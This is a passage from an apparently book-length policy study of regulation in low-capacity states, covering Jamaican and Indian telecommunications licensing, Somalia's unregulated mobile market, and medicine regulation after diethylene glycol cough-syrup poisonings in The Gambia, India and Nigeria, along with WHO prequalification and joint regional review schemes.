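Spiller and Sampson (1993), in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, called the Jamaican system "second-best", a practical response to the country's institutions that would look inefficient elsewhere. The guaranteed return was expensive and gave Cable & Wireless little reason to cut costs, since it could pass them on to customers. Jamaica's regulator made the same criticism in its proposal for price-cap rules (Office of Utilities Regulation, 2001). The company also claimed an exclusive right to provide every kind of telecommunications, based mainly on an 1893 telephone law that did not mention mobile phones or the internet.

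Spiller warned in 1992 that such a high return and such a long monopoly might tempt a later government to reopen the deal. By the late 1990s the government was reopening it. In 1998 a new minister licensed five satellite operators, some of which carried international calls that bypassed Cable & Wireless's network (Lodge and Stirton 2002, *Globalisation and Regulatory Autonomy in Small Developing States*). The company went to court. *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy* (Stirton and Lodge 2002) reports that during the litigation the Attorney General argued that the government had acted unconstitutionally when it granted the 1988 licences.

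Most of the guaranteed return came from fees that foreign telephone companies paid to complete calls into Jamaica. In 1997 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put even more pressure on the arrangement by ordering American companies to cut their payment from 57.5 to 19 cents a minute by January 2001. Jamaica's contract bound the Jamaican government, so it did not protect the company from the FCC's order.

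In 1999 Cable & Wireless agreed to give up its Jamaican monopoly in stages over three years. Its London headquarters wanted to focus on business and data customers rather than household telephone service. In return, the company won temporary limits on competitors' ability to bypass its international network. It also promised 217,000 new lines. The Telecommunications Act 2000 put the agreement into law, and the Office of Utilities Regulation's *Cable & Wireless Jamaica's Price Cap Plan* (2001) describes the switch from a guaranteed return to a price cap in March 2001.

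Jamaica had thus arrived at something close to the British system, about twelve years after choosing not to start with it. Its new regulator, the Office of Utilities Regulation, had opened in 1997 along British lines, but the law gave it power only over "approved organisations", and none had been approved. Until 2000 it could only advise the minister, and Cable & Wireless refused to pay the levy meant to fund it. British aid paid for an expert from Oftel, and Canada also helped. Lodge and Stirton give some credit to foreign advisers, but also to officials in the prime minister's office who protected the reform from hostile ministries. Even after 2000, every rule the regulator made needed Parliament's approval.

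By 2006 Jamaica had more telephones than people, up from fewer than 20 fixed lines per 100 people less than a decade earlier. New mobile companies and cheaper technology account for most of that growth, so it can't all be attributed to the regulator. The rigid contract had financed a network when no other arrangement was likely to, but it also left the country with a monopoly until the company itself was willing to negotiate.

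### What the statistics can show

Economists have also tested the advice to privatize and regulate on much larger groups of countries. *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten 1999) covers 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. Its fixed-effects regressions compare each country with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between countries. They also control for trends common to all countries and for changes in income, population, exports and the risk of expropriation.

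The sample averaged about 4.5 main telephone lines per 100 people. Privatization without a separate regulator was associated with 1.45 fewer lines per 100 people, a large drop, while privatization with one was associated with about 0.2 fewer. The regulator removed most of the loss, but privatization still did not increase the number of lines. The difference was clearer for payphones, a better guide to poor people's access. Privatization alone was associated with about 220 fewer payphones per million people, and privatization with a regulator was associated with almost 650 more.

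Competition did better than either. Each mobile operator not owned by the former state monopoly was associated with about 0.2 more fixed lines per 100 people and a price roughly one US cent lower for a three-minute local call, which cost about seven cents on average. Having a separate regulator did not significantly change the effect of competition on fixed lines. Wallsten therefore warned governments against giving a newly sold company a period of exclusivity, as Jamaica had done.

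Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran (2002), in *An assessment of telecommunications reform in developing countries*, studied 86 countries from 1985 to 1999. They found that privatization and competition each improved performance, but that countries gained most when they combined both with an independent regulator. Countries with all three had 8 per cent more lines and 21 per cent higher productivity than in years of partial or no reform. Countries that privatized before allowing competition ended up with fewer lines than those that introduced both together. Technology and other general trends raised the number of lines per person by 5 per cent a year, so the gain in lines from complete reform was modest, equal to less than two years of that growth.

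These studies have trouble separating cause from effect. A government with a failing telephone company is more likely to sell it, so privatization can look as if it caused bad service that was there already. Wallsten acknowledges this and treats his results as a first attempt. Estimates of regulators' effects have the same problem, since a government able to set up a decent agency is probably better run in other ways.

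Gasmi and Recuero Virto (2008), in *The determinants and impact of telecommunications reforms in developing countries*, tried to deal with this by studying the causes and effects of reform together, also for 86 countries over the same period. They found that countries with high institutional risk and tight budgets were more likely to privatize and to allow competition among digital mobile operators, both of which helped fixed networks grow. The same countries were less likely to create a separate regulator, and the regulator's effect on the network was negative or insignificant. This finding and Wallsten's could both be right, because Wallsten looked at privatization accompanied by a regulator, while Gasmi and Recuero Virto estimated the regulator's own effect. But there is only weak statistical support for advising a poor country to create a regulator in order to get more telephone lines.

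One likely reason for the disagreement is that the data record only whether a regulator exists, so they can't distinguish Oftel from Jamaica's office before 2000, which had a building and a director but no power to decide anything. Wallsten counted any agency that a ministry did not directly control as a regulator, and wished he had data on each one's budget, staff size, training and enforcement powers. Gutiérrez and Berg tried to measure enforcement power and independence in 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that countries with both had more telephone lines. But their index is still a subjective score of zero or one, and they describe it as a sign of serious reform in general.

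Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran's *Liberalizing Basic Telecommunications* (2002) found that Asian governments had created separate regulators but had rarely made them fully independent. In Pakistan and the Philippines, the dominant company set the rates competitors paid to connect to its network, although the regulator could arbitrate disputes. China had no separate regulator and kept a state monopoly, yet it expanded its fixed network from 8 million lines in 1992 to 109 million in 1999. A state that can pay for the network itself does not need to reassure private investors. This fits Levy and Spiller's view that public ownership can be a reasonable choice, though few poor countries could spend on China's scale.

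### India's spectrum licences

India did open its market, but its problems show another way a separate regulator can fall short. It set up the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India in 1997. According to Fink and colleagues, a badly managed licensing process and quarrels between the authority and the ministry then delayed competition in local telephone service. The ministry still issued licences, and the authority could only make recommendations about them. The government also owned the largest fixed-line company.

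Control over who may use radio spectrum gives a government leverage over companies, as Starlink's negotiations in Africa showed, and gives officials something valuable to hand out. In January 2008 India's telecommunications ministry, under A. Raja, offered 122 mobile licences with spectrum, first come, first served, at prices set in 2001, although the country's mobile market had grown enormously since then. The ministry moved the application cut-off back to a date that had already passed and gave applicants less than an hour to collect their offers. Some firms with no telecommunications experience won licences and soon sold large stakes to foreign operators for far more than the licences had cost.

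The authority did not stop this, and it had recommended keeping the old entry fee. Other institutions held the ministry to account. In 2010 the national auditor reported that 85 of the 122 licences had gone to ineligible companies and put the possible loss to the public at up to 1.76 trillion rupees, about US$39 billion. That figure depends on what an auction would have raised, and other estimates were much lower. A public-interest group and an opposition politician took the case to the Supreme Court, which found in February 2012 that the ministry had acted arbitrarily and favoured some applicants at public expense. The court cancelled all 122 licences and ordered an auction.

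The court had held the government to rules when the domestic regulator could not, protecting the public as the Privy Council could have protected Cable & Wireless. It was also slow and blunt. By the time it ruled, four years had passed and companies had built networks. The Norwegian company Telenor had invested heavily in one of the new licensees and had to bid again for spectrum. Etisalat, from the United Arab Emirates, had paid about US$900 million for a stake in another and left India. The first auction, in November 2012, raised only about a third of what the government had expected. The judgment made the next round of licensing fairer, but it also gave foreign investors reason to conclude that an Indian licence was less secure than it looked.

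The evidence of corruption is weaker than the evidence of arbitrariness. In 2017 a trial court acquitted Raja and the other defendants because the prosecution had not proved its case, and investigators appealed. Courts are good at reviewing written decisions that someone challenges, and some have since done this in privacy law. They can't draw up spectrum plans or monitor a market daily. Few countries with thin regulatory capacity also have a supreme court as willing to confront ministers as India's.

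### Somalia's mobile phones

After the state collapsed in 1991, Somalia had no regulator and, for long periods, no working government. Fighting and looting destroyed the old public telephone network. Private companies restored service with satellite links and mobile phones, and by the mid-2000s Somalis could make some of the cheapest calls in Africa. The country passed a communications law only in 2017 and set up a regulator the following year.

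Spiller and Tommasi's account of sunk costs helps to explain why anyone invested. A mobile company could put up one mast at a time, recover the cost quickly and let customers buy their own handsets. With no government in control, nobody could win votes by forcing prices down. Owners were mostly Somalis at home or abroad, who could arrange protection through clan ties and local shareholders. They still faced demands for money from armed groups, a private version of the risk that a licence is meant to prevent.

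Competition held prices down because anyone who bought a second SIM card knew within a day whether calls were cheaper or clearer. It worked less well where companies needed to cooperate. For many years customers of one network often could not call those of another, so people carried several phones. The large companies also came to dominate different regions, so customers had fewer choices than the number of brands suggests. Fixed lines, which Jamaica's contract paid for, never spread widely in Somalia.

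Customers could less easily protect themselves against dangers they could not see. Mobile companies began offering money transfers by phone in 2009, and within a decade most Somali adults used them, usually holding balances in US dollars. Customers could tell at once whether a payment had gone through, but not whether the company held enough cash to repay everyone. A company that held too little could offer the same service at a lower price, so it might even gain customers until they all asked for their money. The central bank issued its first mobile money licence in 2021. Rival companies also could not help much when the armed group al-Shabaab ordered an end to mobile internet service in 2014 and the largest operator in southern Somalia switched it off.

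Phone customers can judge an operator quickly and repeatedly from their own experience of its prices and dropped calls, and a bad choice does them little harm. Someone who buys malaria tablets in a market has none of these advantages. The tablets may look right but contain too little of the drug, and a patient who gets worse can't tell whether the tablets or the disease was the cause.

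## Approving medicines before sale

Patients can't judge a medicine the way they judge a phone service, so most governments require companies to get a regulator's approval before selling one. The United States adopted this rule after a mass poisoning. In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to check that the drug was safe, and the FDA could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the drug, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons made. The next year Congress required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug.

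In 2022 the same solvent killed about 70 children in The Gambia, a West African country of roughly 2.5 million people. Gambian law had required medicines to be approved before sale since 2014.

### What a strong regulator checks

Approval starts when a company submits a registration dossier, which describes the medicine's ingredients, manufacturing process and quality tests, and the evidence that it works. The maker of a generic usually has to show that its version reaches the blood in the same way as the original. Reviewing a dossier requires pharmacists and chemists with time to read it, but not a laboratory. A regulator can also ask for a certificate from the exporting country stating whether the product is on sale there and whether officials inspect the factory.

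Inspectors visit the factory to check whether the company does what its dossier promises. They look at the equipment, the cleaning and the records of each batch (the quantity made in one production run). Inspecting a foreign factory also requires a travel budget and the cooperation of the company or its government.

Batch testing needs a laboratory. Manufacturers normally have to test their raw materials and every finished batch, and the regulator tests a sample of batches to check whether they did. Diethylene glycol is fairly easy to catch this way because it dissolves through the whole batch, so testing a few bottles is enough. Reviewing the dossier would not catch it if the company listed a safe solvent and then bought a cheaper one.

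After a medicine goes on sale, the regulator depends on doctors to report unexpected illness and on its own staff to buy samples from shops for laboratory testing. A recall requires sales records and enough people to visit every pharmacy that stocked the product. Prosecution requires investigators and a court with authority over the company, which is hard to secure when the company is abroad.

### The Gambia in 2022

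Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana, made the four cough and cold syrups that reached The Gambia. According to *AKI Tragedy Exposed*, an investigation by the Gambian news outlet Malagen, the shipment arrived on 14 June 2022 and left the port a week later. The first child died six days later. Doctors at the main hospital in Banjul suspected the syrups as early as July, but the health ministry blamed E. coli bacteria. More than 70 children died within about four months.

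WHO issued an alert in October after its laboratory tests found that diethylene glycol made up between 1 and 21.3 per cent of the syrup, against a usual limit of 0.1 per cent. According to Health Policy Watch's *The Gambia Mandates Pre-shipment Quality Testing for All Medicines Exported from India* (2023), investigators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later concluded that the evidence strongly suggested the imported medicines had caused the outbreak. A Gambian presidential task force reached the same conclusion more firmly.

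India's health ministry said that Maiden had a licence to make the four products for export only and did not sell them in India. It added that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them. India was relying on this test, but The Gambia had no laboratory that could do it and had to send samples abroad once children were dying. Its Medicines Control Agency had also stopped requiring registration. It let importers use a procedure called "listing", which asked for little more than basic information about the supplier and the medicine, so the agency was admitting medicines with little evidence beyond the fact that an Indian company had made them. The task force found listing illegal. In October 2022 the agency had registered only 905 of the more than 5,000 medicines in circulation.

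The lack of a laboratory explains only part of this, because the regulator did not need one to register medicines. A reviewer who looked into Maiden would have found a history of substandard products, and a certificate from India would have shown that the syrups were not on sale there. Malagen attributes the weak checks mainly to conflicts of interest. Gambian pharmacies and importers must have a licensed pharmacist to supervise them, and senior health officials earned money by lending their licences to businesses. The import documents for the contaminated syrups carried the signature of a pharmacist who worked full-time for the Medicines Control Agency. The country's competition commission had warned the health ministry about such arrangements in August 2021, but the ministry did not ask the agency to deal with them until September 2022.

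Even proper registration might not have stopped the shipment. Maiden could have submitted an accurate dossier for a safe recipe and then used a bad solvent in the batches it sent. Only testing those batches would have caught the problem directly.

The recall was also incomplete. By December 2022 the health ministry had collected more than 42,000 bottles, but over 7,000 were still missing. Late that month a nurse at a community health centre gave one of the banned syrups to a four-year-old girl with a fever, and she died on New Year's Day.

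India closed Maiden's factory after inspectors found missing equipment records and false manufacturing and expiry dates. However, the Indian authorities said the samples they had kept from the exported batches contained no trace of the solvents. WHO stood by its own results. Without foreign laboratories willing to test the bottles, The Gambia would have had little evidence to counter India's denial.

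### Testing before shipment

Since 1 July 2023, The Gambia has required a private Indian company, Quntrol Laboratories, to check every shipment of medicine from India before it leaves. The exporter requests an inspection, and Quntrol takes samples and sends them to a laboratory approved by the Gambian agency. If the samples pass, Quntrol issues a certificate, which Gambian customs requires before releasing the goods. The agency obtained batch testing without building a laboratory, and because it chose Quntrol itself, exporters can't pick a more lenient company.

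The requirement covers only India. Between October and December 2022, the Gambian agency's tests found the same kinds of solvent in a syrup from Cambodia and another from Pakistan. According to Malagen, the agency did not warn importers until February 2023 and never told the public. In October 2023, a new law removed compulsory registration for medicines from countries with a "stringent regulatory authority". India would not normally qualify, so the law did not reopen the route that Maiden's syrups had taken. But importers had lobbied for the law, and an agency board member complained that it legalised much the same shortcut as listing.

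India introduced its own export test a month before the Gambian one. From 1 June 2023, companies could export cough syrup only with a certificate from an approved laboratory, under the Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *Amendment in Export Policy of Cough Syrup* (2023). Laboratories had received samples from 445 batches by 20 December that year, according to BioSpectrum India's *Stringent testing protocols in place for export of Indian cough syrup samples* (2023). This was a notable change for an exporting country, since India was now checking products that only foreigners would take.

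In October 2024, a notification from the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (2024) narrowed the rule by allowing officials to waive the test for syrup going to the United States, Britain, the European Union and six other countries with strong regulators. It also let a factory export untested syrup to any country if one of those regulators had approved the factory, or the relevant section of it, for any product. Factories that pass an American or European inspection are probably among India's safest. But an approval based on tablets is weak evidence that a company checks the solvents in its syrups, and The Gambia has no say in the waiver.

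### The children the export rule did not cover

India's export test did not apply to syrup sold within India. In September and October 2025 at least 24 Indian children died after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup made by Sresan Pharmaceutical Manufacturer in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. Most of the children lived in one district of Madhya Pradesh, in central India. Government tests found that the syrup was 48.6 per cent diethylene glycol, nearly 500 times the limit. Dawn's *WHO says India has much to do on toxic cough syrup* (2025) reports that WHO had called the missing domestic test a "regulatory gap".

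In the Coldrif case, India's weak point was inspection rather than thin capacity in The Gambia's sense, since India has many laboratories, a large body of drug law and working courts. *Toxic Cough Syrup, Weak Oversight* (Bukhari, 2025) describes a divided system in which the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO) sets national standards and oversees new drugs and imports, while the states license and inspect most manufacturers. Many state regulators are short of inspectors and accredited laboratories. After the deaths, inspectors recorded more than 350 violations at Sresan's factory, including rusted machinery and a lack of proper quality testing.

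Indian law already required companies to test every batch of raw material and finished product, but CDSCO acknowledged in October 2025 that some were not doing so. India had also ordered factories to upgrade to WHO-recommended standards. Sadam and Das of Reuters found that small firms had won an extra year, until the end of 2025, and that Sresan had not upgraded. Udaya Bhaskar, of a confederation representing India's drug control officers, told them that the original deadline would have prevented the deaths. He may be right, but Sresan was already breaking the older standards, and an earlier deadline would have helped only if someone had visited the factory to enforce it.

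Indonesia's experience also suggests that a strong regulator can miss such contamination. More than 200 Indonesian children died in 2022 from syrups that local companies had made with contaminated ingredients, although WHO has since recognised Indonesia's regulator as one that others can rely on. Dealers sometimes sell industrial solvent with a pharmaceutical label, so a manufacturer that trusts the label can poison people by accident.

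Sadam and Das also reported that India planned to phase out the export test once factories had finished upgrading. Bhaskar supported this, arguing that manufacturers should test their own batches and the government should make sure they do. Strong regulators usually work this way, but the approach depends on inspections that Indian states have often failed to carry out. WHO responded that companies should test medicines and raw materials throughout production as well as at the end.

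The export test appears to have continued until at least 31 August 2026. CDSCO's *Details of No. of Batches of Cough Syrup Samples Received for Testing* (2026) lists 349 batches under analysis on that date, about half of them in private laboratories. The list does not show which batches were for export, although CDSCO's similar counts in 2023 came from the export rule.

### New rules and slow courts

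In October 2025 the body that sets India's drug standards began requiring manufacturers to test syrups for the poison diethylene glycol and the related ethylene glycol before selling them at home or abroad. *Govt tightens sale of cough syrups* (Singh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government ended an exemption that had let shops in villages of fewer than 1,000 people sell syrups without a full retail licence. Licensed sellers are easier to find in a recall, though doctors had prescribed Coldrif to many of its victims.

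Business Standard's *CDSCO mandates digital batch-wise clearance for high-risk pharma solvents* (2026) reports that, under an order of 27 October 2026, suppliers of ten ingredients, including propylene glycol and glycerine, may not distribute a pharmaceutical-grade batch until they have entered its details in a government database and received a clearance certificate. This should make bad batches easier to trace. But the system issues certificates based on what suppliers enter, and a manufacturer that buys cheap industrial solvent from an ordinary chemical dealer avoids the database, so state inspectors would still have to find that manufacturer.

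President Adama Barrow opened The Gambia's National Food and Drug Quality Control Laboratory in June 2026 and said that the deaths had led to the investment, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). The laboratory now lets the country check shipments from anywhere and test a suspect bottle in days. WHO has also developed a cheaper test for the two solvents. Neither the laboratory nor the test makes the agency more independent of the importers. After the inquiry the government removed the agency's director, but Malagen reported in late 2023 that the new head still supervised a pharmacy.

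Punishment has taken longer. Bereaved Gambian families sued in the High Court, and in late July 2026, four years after the first deaths, the judge set a date for the final written arguments, according to The Point's *Court sets date for final brief adoption in AKI case* (2026). In India, Sadam and Das found no record of anyone going to jail for the deaths abroad. A Haryana court sentenced two Maiden executives to prison in February 2023, but for substandard medicine sent to Vietnam about a decade earlier, and it let them stay free to appeal. Police acted much faster over Coldrif, arresting Sresan's founder within weeks on suspicion of manslaughter. The victims and the factory in that case were both in India, so the police didn't need evidence or cooperation from another country.

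Uzbekistan shows that a host state's courts can punish some of the people responsible for a harmful medicine when those people are within reach. Children there began dying in late 2022 from a syrup made by another Indian company, Marion Biotech. In February 2024 an Uzbek court convicted 23 people, including officials, over the deaths of 68 children and sentenced the head of the company that had imported the syrup to 20 years in prison. Unlike The Gambia, Uzbekistan had compulsory testing, but prosecutors said the importer had paid officials about US$33,000 to skip it.

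### How common bad medicines are

Mass poisonings draw attention because many children die in one place, but when patients who were already ill die because an antibiotic or malaria tablet was too weak, often nobody suspects the medicine. To estimate the size of this problem, WHO reviewed 100 surveys of medicine quality, published between 2007 and 2016, that tested more than 48,000 samples from 88 low- and middle-income countries. Of all the samples combined, 10.5 per cent failed.

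The figure combines substandard and falsified medicines. A substandard medicine comes from an authorised maker but fails its quality standards, for instance because of poor manufacturing or storage in a hot warehouse. A falsified medicine carries deliberately false information about what it is or who made it. Many of the surveys could not distinguish the two, since a tablet with too little active ingredient may be either.

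WHO's figure is the failure rate among the medicines that researchers happened to test, though it is often misread as the share of all medicines sold. Most surveys looked at malaria drugs and antibiotics, some researchers sampled shops they already distrusted, and WHO did not weight the results by how much of each medicine people bought. These choices could easily make the rate too high. Surveys that measure only the active ingredient make it too low, because a syrup with the right amount of medicine in a poisonous solvent would pass. A later review by Ozawa and colleagues, which used only surveys with at least 50 samples, put the rate at 13.6 per cent overall and 18.7 per cent in Africa, so the general scale of the problem seems fairly certain, even though the exact rate is not.

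Estimates of the resulting deaths are less certain. Modellers at the University of Edinburgh, working for WHO, assumed that about a tenth of antibiotics were substandard or falsified. They calculated that these drugs cause about 72,000 child deaths from pneumonia a year if they still have some effect, and about 169,000 if they have none. Nobody has measured which of these two assumptions about their effect is closer to the truth.

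### Nigeria after 2001

At the start of the century, Nigeria's medicines were worse than WHO's average. Taylor and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2001 that 48 per cent of 581 samples from pharmacies in Lagos and Abuja fell outside official quality limits. Nigeria already had a regulator, the National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control (NAFDAC), created by decree in 1993 after a syrup containing diethylene glycol killed more than 100 children in 1990. For its first eight years, the agency did little to stop the trade in bad medicines.

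In April 2001 President Olusegun Obasanjo appointed Dora Akunyili, a pharmacology professor whose sister had died after taking fake insulin, to run NAFDAC. Akunyili dismissed corrupt staff, published the names of fake products, and restricted medicine imports to a few ports and airports so that inspectors could concentrate there. The agency banned dozens of Indian and Chinese companies from the market and raided the large open markets that supplied many of the country's drug sellers. It also appointed independent analysts in India and China to test medicines before shipment, the arrangement The Gambia adopted two decades later. Traders fought back, and in December 2003 gunmen fired on Akunyili's car and a bullet grazed her head. Arsonists burned NAFDAC offices the following year.

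NAFDAC reported that the share of counterfeit medicines fell from about 41 per cent in 2001 to about 17 per cent in 2006. The size of the fall is uncertain because the agency had an interest in a good result and the surveys were not identical. Later independent work suggests that the improvement was real. Kaur and colleagues bought more than 3,000 packs of malaria medicine in the Nigerian city of Enugu and reported in 2015 that 9.3 per cent were of poor quality and only 1.2 per cent were falsified. The study covered only one type of medicine in one city, so it can't represent the whole country, but falsified products were by then fairly rare in a place where fake medicines had once been common.

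The agency already had its legal powers before 2001, so new legislation does not explain the change. It gained a leader whom importers could not bribe and a president who protected her from them. This gives some support to Chesterman's complaint that success stories in technology governance rely on outstanding individuals. However, NAFDAC reached WHO's maturity level 3 in 2022, more than 13 years after Akunyili left.

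The campaign had concentrated on imports and market traders, leaving a gap in the oversight of local manufacturing. In late 2008 a Nigerian company made a teething syrup called My Pikin with solvent from an unlicensed dealer. The solvent contained diethylene glycol, and at least 84 children died. NAFDAC identified the syrup, recalled it and closed the factory, but it had not prevented the company from using a solvent that the company should have tested. In 2013 a Nigerian court sentenced two of the company's employees to seven years in prison and ordered the company to be wound up.

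## Relying on other regulators and pooling capacity

The Gambia hired a company in India to test shipments it could not test itself. Countries can also get outside help with other regulatory work, especially reviewing a company's dossier, which takes more expert time than many of them have. Reliance means a regulator bases its own decision on the assessment of another regulator it trusts, without repeating the full review.

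A country with thin regulatory capacity can rely on a medicine review by WHO, a strong foreign regulator, neighbouring countries that share the work or, since 2025, a continental agency. In each case the national regulator still issues the licence and keeps full legal responsibility for the medicine, as Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo (2026) explain in *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa*. Patients harmed by a bad medicine can seek redress from its maker or their own government, but they have little recourse against the outside experts who judged it safe.

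### Prequalification and the donors' purchasing rule

WHO's prequalification programme began in 1987 to guide vaccine purchases by UNICEF, the UN children's fund. It added medicines in 2001 in response to HIV. A manufacturer applies voluntarily and submits a dossier. WHO's assessors review the evidence, inspect the factory if they need to, and list the product if it passes. WHO can't keep an unlisted product off any market, and like other UN agencies it is generally immune from lawsuits in national courts.

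Prequalification has force because major buyers require it or an equivalent approval. The Global Fund, which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment in poor countries, buys only products that WHO has prequalified or that a regulator on WHO's list of trusted authorities has approved. So do UNICEF, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the main government donors. A company that fails the review loses customers who buy for dozens of countries at once, and no inspector, court or minister in those countries has to act. The American HIV programme PEPFAR relied on the FDA in a similar way. The FDA had granted 258 full or tentative approvals for HIV medicines by August 2024. Tentative approval means that a medicine meets American standards but that a patent or similar right still bars it from the American market. Countries often waived their own registration for medicines that donors supplied, so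 the donor's purchasing rule replaced a national licence.

This kind of enforcement reaches only the products that donors buy. WHO had prequalified about 1,143 products by December 2024, including diagnostic tests and mosquito-control products. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite an estimate that prequalified products account for only about a tenth of WHO's list of essential medicines, and few of them treat chronic diseases. Ordinary cough syrups, such as those that killed children in The Gambia, fell outside the system. The programme was not built to assess them, and no large donor was buying them, so no buyer insisted on a check.

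Prequalification can also be slow. WHO's full reviews took about 17 months on average in 2022, according to *Can Africa regulate as a continent?*, an article in In Development by the regulatory researcher Enlli McAleese. The programme has a small permanent staff and depends heavily on outside consultants. RotaTeq is a vaccine against a diarrhoeal disease that kills mainly children in poor countries. American and European regulators approved it in 2006, but Gavi could not buy it until WHO prequalified it in 2010.

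The purchasing rule also excludes some capable manufacturers. Incepta's oral cholera vaccine has been licensed in Bangladesh since 2020, but the company can't apply for prequalification because WHO does not yet rate the country's regulator as functional for vaccines. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo want donors to accept approvals from any regulator at WHO's maturity level 3 or above, partly because governments now get little commercial reward for bringing a regulator up to that level. They acknowledge that such regulators can be stronger in some functions than others, so donors would need to check the functions behind each approval before loosening a rule that works.

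A medicine prequalified by WHO still needs a national licence before a company can sell it on the ordinary market. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* explains that WHO offers to share its reports with national regulators, which then promise a decision within 90 days. By 2023, 59 countries had signed up for medicines, but only a fraction of them had completed any registrations this way. A good outside review may not be enough for a quick decision. When the maker of a new meningitis vaccine applied across Africa around 2010, *Regulatory Pathways That Facilitated Timely Registration* reports, four countries that said they used an expedited procedure recommended by WHO took 15 to 25 months. Rwanda took six months under its own rules and Kenya took 34. Much of the delay probably came from national paperwork and committees, which WHO's scientists could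 not speed up.

### Relying on a listed foreign authority

A regulator can also rely directly on a national or regional authority such as the FDA or the European Medicines Agency, both of which are WHO Listed Authorities. To earn that status, a regulator must pass a benchmarking exercise and a performance evaluation, and WHO grants the status only for a stated scope of work. In October 2025 no African regulator had it.

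The company applies in the new country and supplies the foreign regulator's assessment report, preferably unredacted. Local staff then check that the product is the same one and look at anything specific to their country, such as storage in a hot climate. Checking that the product is the same is essential, because a company may make one version for a strict market and another for export, but it is also hard. A 2021 study by the Pan American Health Organization found that neither the FDA nor Health Canada published details of generics such as their full composition and the factory's address.

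South Africa has the best evidence on what reliance saves. Its medicines regulator, SAHPRA, opened in 2018 with a backlog of about 16,000 applications. In *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority*, Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2025) compared applications that SAHPRA reviewed in full with those it reviewed using a trusted regulator's report. For a generic, the median full review took 84.7 hours of assessors' time and cost US$4,602, while a reliance review took 24.6 hours and cost US$855. Reliance also shortened the median time to authorise a new drug from 619 days to 446, according to *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*.

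These comparisons probably overstate the savings from reliance somewhat, because SAHPRA did not assign applications at random, and companies that already had a European or American approval may have submitted better dossiers. But a saving of about 70 per cent in hours is too large for these differences to explain entirely. SAHPRA could spend the money it saves on work for which companies pay no fee. The savings on 36 generic applications would cover the roughly US$135,000 it budgeted in 2023/24 for laboratory tests of medicines sampled from the market.

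South Africa also had help that few countries could count on. Outside funders paid for most of the contracted assessors who cleared the backlog. The country's regulator, one of the richer ones in Africa, drew the largest group of assessors mainly from poorer regulators on the continent, including those of Zimbabwe, Zambia, Namibia and Botswana.

Poorer regulators have used reliance less. *Needs-driven talent and competency development for the next generation of regulatory scientists* reports that in 2020 it accounted for 41 per cent of current applications in South Africa, 11.6 per cent in Zimbabwe and 2.6 per cent in Ghana. One likely reason is that many generics sold in Africa come from companies that never applied to a European or American regulator, so there is no foreign assessment to use. Countries have to review those medicines themselves or share the work with other countries.

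### ZaZiBoNa

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began sharing medicine reviews in 2013 through a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community now take part, although only nine were active members in 2021. Active members need their own assessors or inspectors and a law requiring medicines to be registered. The others can follow the work without doing reviews.

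Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*, describe the joint review process. A company sends the same dossier to at least two active countries, pays each country's fee and agrees to a joint review. A coordinator gives the dossier to one country for a first review and to another for a second, and WHO checks the quality of their reports. Assessors from the member countries then discuss the medicine at a quarterly meeting and send any questions to the company through the national regulators. After about two rounds, they recommend approval or refusal.

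ZaZiBoNa has no legal status, so its recommendations are only advice, and each country makes its own decision and answers for it. This helped the scheme start quickly, because no government had to give up fees or sovereignty. The assessors have also been willing to recommend refusal. Of the 203 applications completed by October 2019, 56 per cent received a positive recommendation and 20 per cent a negative one, and companies withdrew the rest. A joint recommendation to refuse may make it easier for a small regulator to turn down a well-connected company, though a minister can still ignore it.

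The South African figures allow a rough estimate of the time that joint review saves. If a company applied to ten countries to sell the same generic, ten separate full reviews at 84.7 hours each would take 847 hours, more than four months of work for one assessor.

In a joint review, two countries do the full review between them. That should take about 84.7 hours, because the South African figure already includes a second reviewer and the company's answers to questions. If each of the other eight countries spends 24.6 hours on the joint report, as a South African assessor did on a foreign one, the total is 84.7 + (8 × 24.6) = 281.5 hours, a third of the original figure. If the second country repeats the whole review, the total rises to about 366 hours, still less than half the original figure.

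The estimate leaves out travel, meetings and coordination. It also assumes that all ten countries would otherwise have done a full review. Malawi and Namibia had eight assessors each in 2021, so some countries would have done a shorter review or left the application in a queue. Joint review would save these countries fewer hours but give them a better assessment than they could have produced alone.

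Each country still has to:

- accept the application and pass on the assessors' questions
- put the medicine before its own expert committee and check the label
- grant or refuse the licence, and defend that decision if someone challenges it
- approve later changes to the recipe or factory
- track side effects, test samples from shops and organise recalls

The first three tasks have held ZaZiBoNa back. By December 2021 it had assessed 333 applications, taking a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation, while some members took more than 650 days to approve a medicine through their own procedures. But the 12 months don't include the time each country then took to make its own decision. Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2022) surveyed the nine active regulators for *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*. Only two thought that the scheme had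 shortened approvals, and eight blamed their own shortage of staff.

East Africa has done better on speed. The median time for a joint assessment fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, according to Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*. Joint assessment does not account for all of the improvement, because national reviews in Kenya and Tanzania also became faster in the scheme's early years, partly due to the common application format it introduced. Companies did not always use the results. In 2015 Roche took two cancer medicines through the East African procedure and received a positive recommendation within months. Tanzania registered them within four months of the joint application, compared with its usual average of 15. But Roche registered them in only three of the six participating countries, because the smaller markets were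 not worth the separate fees and paperwork.

### The African Medicines Agency

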